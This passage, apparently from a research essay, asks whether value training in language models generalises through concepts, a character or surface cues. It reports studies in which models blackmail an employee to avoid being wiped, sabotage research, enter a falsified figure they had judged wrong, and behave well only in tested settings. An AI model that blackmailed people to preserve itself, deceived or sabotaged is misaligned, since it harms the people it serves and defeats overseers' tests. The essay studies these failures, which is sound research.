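Even complete convergence would show only that a model forms the concept, which would be evidence against word associations alone but not against bypassing. A preference for simple solutions can favour both concepts and shortcuts. In pretraining, one representation of unfairness may be the simplest way to predict thousands of different stories, but in value training on stories of one kind, the simplest solution may be to react to their wording. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks and note that shortcuts may be more efficient for special purposes.

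### How a robust concept can spread harmful training

The toy model treats good and bad lessons the same way. If training teaches approval of unfair acts, the target response is −1, and the response to a new phrasing is −0.2, −0.5 or −0.8 when training uses 1, 4 or 16 phrasings. Anything that helps good training generalize to the envelope story also helps bad training do so. If training bypasses the concept, the damage spreads less but is harder to find, because the model behaves well in any test that lacks the cue.

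Experiments on emergent misalignment show that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Owain Evans, who leads the research group TruthfulAI, offered an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chat model plays the character of an assistant, and training it on secretly flawed code changes which character fits its training examples. In pretraining text, someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general than to be kind and honest about everything else, so a generally bad character fits the new examples better.

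If Evans is right, the effects of harmful training can spread through a representation of character without involving a concept of unfairness or harm. We would also expect them to spread widely through a representation of general evaluation, so a wide spread doesn't show which representation is responsible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before harmful training help predict which questions it will later answer badly, which suggests that the spread follows existing representations. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that these effects can depend on surface features of the data, such as the length of responses.

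Evans expects narrow training in good behaviour to spread much as bad training does, but with different practical consequences. A response of 0.8 after good training falls a fifth short of the intended effect, while a response of −0.8 after bad training still does most of the possible harm. In Evans's example, a model with a billion users and a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect about a million people. Developers also want more than general goodness, including a particular balance between ethics and users' wishes, whereas almost any kind of misalignment is bad.

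### Knowing what is fair and acting on it

Training could act on the right concept and still change only what the model says about other people's conduct. Experiments on emergent misalignment seem to reveal a direction for "goodness" in language models. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that having such a concept does not mean that the concept drives the model's behaviour, especially once the model becomes more capable and faces very different situations. The article also doubts that the concept is the right one. The concept might give too much weight to social consensus, for example, and a system that pursued it relentlessly could do great harm.

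The gap between judgment and action can be measured in current models. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 248 scenarios with the help of two language models and asked other models about each one in two separate conversations. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. An average below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure. When told it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

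In scenarios that passed a screening for stable judgments, Reblitz-Richardson found that about one time in five this model took an action it had judged wrong. The model could reason before judging but had to choose its action by giving only a letter, which might explain some of the contradictions. However, it contradicted itself less often in versions with the same formats and no pressure, so the pressure had a separate effect.

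Later training strongly affects this gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap, but the test detected none in Ai2's Tulu 3, which starts from the same pretrained weights. The two models therefore began with the same moral representations, and only their later training can explain why one acted against its judgment more than the other. All these models are small, and the scenarios offered a fixed list of options. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

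When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions matched their own judgments more closely. But Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present, and in these, reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule and less likely to protect the person. For a model like this, a written rule may be an easier cue to use than harm, and reasoning can lead it to act without using the concept of harm, just as training can.

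## Experiments on how far value training carries over

Anthropic trained its Claude models not to harm people, and that training was enough for ordinary conversations. In 2025, the company tested models from several developers, including its own, in fictional workplace dilemmas and found that some of them did serious harm. In one dilemma, a model handled a company's email, which showed that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

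In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety examples were chats in which the model had no access to tools, such as an email account. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. They compared several ways to close the gap, using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas.

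### Near-copies of the test and advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model took the harmful option in three dilemmas, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. They first trained it on thousands of new dilemmas built like the test, keeping only answers in which the assistant had not taken the harmful option.

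| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the ordinary good answers helped little, which was surprising because each answer showed the right action in a situation much like the test. To get better answers, the researchers told the model writing them to weigh its ethical obligations, then deleted this instruction before training. In a published example, the assistant reasons that changing performance data would be falsifying records. A model may be able to imitate an unexplained action without representing the temptation, but to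 predict an explanation it has to connect the facts of the case with why the tempting action would be wrong.

Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, while the model trained on advice got the best overall result. The larger set of near-copies included the ethical explanations, so adding explanations was not enough to make the training carry over. This fits the case in which training bypasses a concept, because the model behaves well in situations structured like the test but changes little elsewhere.

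Training on near-copies of the test also makes the test less useful as a warning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

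In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses the options, with no tools and nothing at stake. Training on these conversations still made Claude much less likely to blackmail Kyle, so changing what it recommends to other people also changed what it does itself. A model's advice and actions can easily differ. For example, OLMo-3 recommended the honest figure to Dana but entered a false one when told that it was Dana.

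Claude wrote the advice scenarios from separate sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. It then rewrote each answer to match the relevant section. Without the rewriting, the trained model still took the harmful option 19 per cent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. But the rewriting may have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons. The range of sections also probably made the advice more varied than the near-copies, and if the toy model is right, that variety would help by itself. A fairer test of whether the reasons matter would compare two sets of advice that have the same scenarios and recommendations, but only one of which gives reasons for the recommendations.

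The success of the advice data fits two of the four cases about equally well. Training may have attached Claude's conduct to concepts such as deception and coercion, or to a general sense of good and bad. The model's judgments of rude guests could again help distinguish the two cases.

### When values belong to a character

In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. A concept of sabotage should apply whatever the AI is called, so some of the model's good behaviour depended on its playing a particular character. None of the four cases quite covers this possible route.

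Kutasov and colleagues tried to change a model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a base model on invented documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that follow it, then trained it on ordinary chat examples. A large mixture of the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table because this experiment had a different starting point. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other harmful choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

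Many of the stories, which were not about blackmail, described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set a boundary or coped with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these psychological details matter, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses.

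After training on the documents, models still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference. If values carry over through a character, they may reach every language and situation in which the model plays that character, even those unlike anything in the training data. They may also fail when a user gives the model another name or role. This kind of carryover has the same effects as bypassing with an unusually broad cue.

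The researchers also tested whether varying the format of the training examples helped. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to prompts from ordinary safety training, but kept the users' requests the same. Claude never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. It had apparently linked good behaviour partly to the format of chats without tools, and the more varied prompts weakened that link.

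None of these experiments measured how Claude represents harm or dishonesty. The article states that several of its findings have no complete mechanistic explanation. Its evidence for what the model learned comes from the model's behaviour and written reasons, and those reasons may be becoming a less complete record of its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

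Lindsey, writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less optimistic about alignment training as a whole, saying that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report failures as well as successes, and their successful methods may be exceptions among the many that a developer tries. Lindsey's statement is a general judgment in a description of research plans, so it does not show how often training fails or which of the four cases the failures fit.

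Training against several tests at once has given better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent worked on one failure and tried to improve scores on several benchmarks for it at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A method that has to work on several benchmarks can rely less on the format of any one of them. But carrying over from one test of deception to another requires less generalization than carrying over from giving advice to refusing blackmail, and better scores do not show whether the model was using a concept of deception.

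### Moral statements and moral stories in a small model

Reblitz-Richardson examined a model's internals after moral training but did not test its behavior. The experiment used separate copies of OLMo-2 1B, all taken from step 1,000 of its pretraining. One copy was trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, and another on half a million tokens of short statements made from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong". A third was trained on Darwin, as a control without moral lessons.

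Probes trained on the standard moral pairs reached almost the same accuracy in all three copies, 0.74 in the one trained on the stories and 0.75 in those trained on the statements and on Darwin. The snapshot had scored about 0.80 at its best layer before this training, so neither kind of moral text made moral words easier for the probes to detect. Another 3,000 steps of ordinary pretraining, which used thousands of times more text, raised the average over all layers to 0.94.

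The copies differed in how much noise their probes could tolerate. At first, the copy trained on statements seemed clearly the most fragile, with a tolerance of 5.63, against 7.38 after the stories and 6.94 after Darwin. Part of the difference again came from scale, because the numbers in its hidden states were about 10 per cent smaller. Reblitz-Richardson later corrected for this and replaced the coarse scale of noise levels with an exact calculation. Tolerance was then 1.37 after the statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two texts. The estimated difference between stories and statements was 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which only just excludes zero.

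Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised the templates and that this left its moral representations with narrow margins. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, supports the claim of memorisation. It fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for the statements but only from 4.3 to 4.0 for the stories. The model had learned to produce "Stealing is wrong" and similar sentences, but its hidden states did not separate moral from neutral sentences any better.

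The moral stories had about the same effect as Darwin, so this does not show that they strengthen a moral representation. The harm may come from repetition alone. Researchers could test this by training a fourth copy on equally repetitive sentences, such as "Copper is a metal", and checking whether the moral probes become as fragile. The experiment also used only the standard pairs and a very early snapshot, so it mainly concerns the detection of moral words.

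The experiment did not test behaviour, so it is unclear which of the four cases the result fits. The model learned the sentences but its representation did not improve, which is roughly what bypassing would look like inside a model. This result is not a reason for developers to avoid stating values outright. The documents that improved Claude's behaviour also described values directly, but in many different ways, whereas the small model saw the same few sentence patterns repeatedly.

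### Training in one language and testing in others

Some of the clearest evidence on whether value training carries over between languages comes from training models against toxic text, meaning insults, threats and obscenity. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of continuations of a text to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. All 24,576 pairs were in English. They then gave each model about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages and generated 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

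| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted fewer than 2 per cent of these models' parameters but all the parameters of the two smallest. On standard knowledge tests in four languages, the larger BLOOM model did about as well after the training as before. But the training made continuations less fluent on average and, in the larger models, less varied.

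To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues studied neurons in the feed-forward part of mGPT. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

feed-forward output = activity₁ × vector₁ + activity₂ × vector₂ + …

The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Of these, 36 were active while the model continued the provocative English prompts. These 36 were also active in many of the other languages, and some of their vectors made related words in several languages more likely. After the English training, the neurons' activity fell in every language.

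Li and colleagues also reduced the activity of these 36 neurons without any training. Average toxicity over the 17 languages fell by 82 per cent, from 0.175 to 0.032. This is close to the 77 per cent reduction that preference tuning achieved in the same model, although the two measurements used different methods of generating text. The result is especially useful because few studies measure both a shared representation and the transfer of training in one model. To prove that the training worked mainly through these neurons, researchers would still have to restore the neurons' former activity after training and see whether the toxic text returns in all 17 languages.

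The neurons represent something closer to vocabulary than to a concept of harm. One promotes words for sex in several languages. Another, which the researchers also list under sexual content, promotes words such as "girl", "women", "femmes" and "vrouwen", which are not toxic. A third promotes words such as "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud". Training that makes such neurons less active can make a model less obscene in Spanish without teaching it what is wrong with an insult, and it might also make the model less likely to mention women.

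Word associations could therefore explain the study's results, provided that the associations cross languages. A model that has learned to associate "sexo" with "sex" can apply its English training to Spanish, but this would not help it with the envelope story. An insult made entirely of polite words would test whether a model has learned more than word associations, as would the culture-specific insults that Li and colleagues did not analyse separately.

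The effect of the English training varied between languages, and Li and colleagues could partly predict it before training. For 200 prompts, they checked how often mGPT's hidden state for a sentence in another language was closest to its hidden state for the English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with more of these matches. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

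Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the best matches and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Most of these four also differ from English in grammar and script. With 17 languages, it is hard to tell whether similar hidden states cause the transfer or whether plentiful text and a close relationship to English improve both the matches and the transfer.

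According to Li and colleagues, earlier research found that training models in English to refuse harmful requests transferred much less well to other languages, sometimes even to a widely used one such as Chinese. This may be because a model becomes less toxic if certain words become less likely, whatever the prompt means, whereas to refuse a request it has to recognise that the request is harmful and respond strongly enough to decline. Harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik produced a response well below that level. If this explanation is right, toxicity may be a poor guide to how well training in fairness or honesty would transfer, because those values seldom depend on avoiding particular words.

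*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that harmful training in one language also weakened two models' safeguards in many others, but didn't reduce their ability to answer questions in those languages. A shared mechanism for refusing would explain this at least as well as a shared concept of harm.

### What narrow harmful training changes

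Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training a model to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

The broad effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code. The code was insecure in both experiments, but only the first showed the assistant giving people something harmful they had not asked for. The effect of training therefore seems to depend on what a response implies about the assistant's motives, not just on its words. The requests were also worded differently, which could have contributed, but it is hard to see why a cue in the wording would lead the model to praise Nazis.

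The effect also extends beyond the training topic. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* examined models trained on other kinds of harmful advice. When a model was trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports, 90 per cent of its misaligned answers were not about sport. Training on bad financial advice even led to fewer mentions of finance than training on insecure code did.

This spread also appears in the models' internal representations. Models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice acquired very similar directions for misalignment, with cosines above 0.8. Removing a direction found in one of these models also improved the behaviour of models trained on the other kinds of data. Narrow training can therefore act on a broad representation, as we would expect if models represent general evaluation. But the direction might just as well represent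 a malicious character, which is Evans's explanation. Researchers could test this by comparing it with the directions that separate good from bad manners and sound from careless work in the same model. A resemblance would suggest general evaluation, while a character would be more likely if the direction mainly changed how the model describes its own intentions.

However, a study that measures representations and behaviour in the same model can still link the behaviour to the wrong internal change. *An Emergent Mirage* repeatedly trained models towards misalignment and back while tracking their behaviour and the resulting internal changes. It reproduced emergent misalignment, but the sudden internal shifts that earlier research had treated as its signature did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. Models also seemed to recover rapidly after a little good training, but most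 of that apparent speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

How far the misalignment spreads depends on the form of the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on harmful responses from one combination of task and subject, then varied each separately. Changing the task mattered more than changing the subject, which made relatively little difference, and misalignment was usually strongest when the task was the same as in training. It also transferred strongly in both directions between advice and tutoring, which are similar tasks. Models therefore seem to learn partly something broad and partly something tied to the form of the training examples. This result falls between general evaluation and bypassing, a mixture that the toy model allows.

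*Conditional misalignment* studied three common remedies for the effects of training on harmful data: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during harmful training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. After such remedies, models can appear safe in ordinary tests but still misbehave when the context contains certain cues. For instance, a model that had learned to write insecure code might answer questions about its values well and misbehave only when a prompt looked like a programming task. Bypassing predicts this result for harmful training. Claude's near-copies showed the opposite pattern, with good behaviour appearing only in familiar settings.

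The third remedy resembles an observation in *Teaching Claude Why* about training on good answers. If a prompt says that cheating on a coding task is allowed, an assistant that cheats need not be a bad one, so training on its answer should change the model's character less. Kutasov and colleagues did the reverse by putting an instruction to be ruthless before exemplary answers. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour more than training on exemplary answers without the instruction. Behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character than behaving well without one. Both results make sense if training strengthens whatever would best explain the response in its context, but neither shows whether training strengthens a character or a moral concept.

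If languages share this broad representation, emergent misalignment should carry over from one language to others. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests this by training Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models, on harmful English text and evaluating the models in eight languages. It concludes that circuits shared between languages can spread such failures. As with refusal, a shared circuit need not be a shared moral concept. One could investigate further by extracting the misalignment direction from English and removing it while the model answers in each of the other languages. If this restored good behaviour in Chinese, the English training would have acted on something that both languages use.

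### Measuring a concept and its transfer in the same model

The experiments on Claude and those of Chen and colleagues tested behaviour but did not measure a moral concept. The experiment on stories and statements measured only a representation of moral words. Li and colleagues measured both a representation and behaviour, but for toxic vocabulary. The research on emergent misalignment comes closest to studying a broad value, although the direction it found may represent a character rather than a value.

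Researchers could run an experiment on fairness using an open model with a known fairness direction that works on compositional pairs. They would train one copy on near-identical stories about employers who favour relatives, and another on varied advice about unfair treatment. Both copies would then judge the envelope story in English and Chinese, along with the version in which Tom did all the work and the bonus was fair. The two training sets should have the same amount of text and the same number of objections.

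Removing the original fairness direction from each trained copy would show how much its behaviour depends on the concept. If training had linked the objections to fairness, the removal should weaken them for both the familiar stories and the envelope story. Otherwise, objections to familiar stories should mostly remain. In the toy model, where the wording signal is twice as strong as the concept, removing the concept lowers the response to familiar stories by a fifth after training on one phrasing and by four fifths after training on 16.

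A few controls would make the result easier to interpret. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether the removal itself causes general damage to the model. Removing a direction for bad manners would help test whether the model relies on general evaluation rather than fairness, which would be more likely if this weakened objections to the foreman as much as removing fairness did. Giving the model another name would test how far its new values are tied to a particular character. Because training can move a concept's direction, researchers should also locate the fairness direction again in each trained copy. If they removed only the old direction, the new values could seem to bypass the concept of fairness even if they were attached to it.
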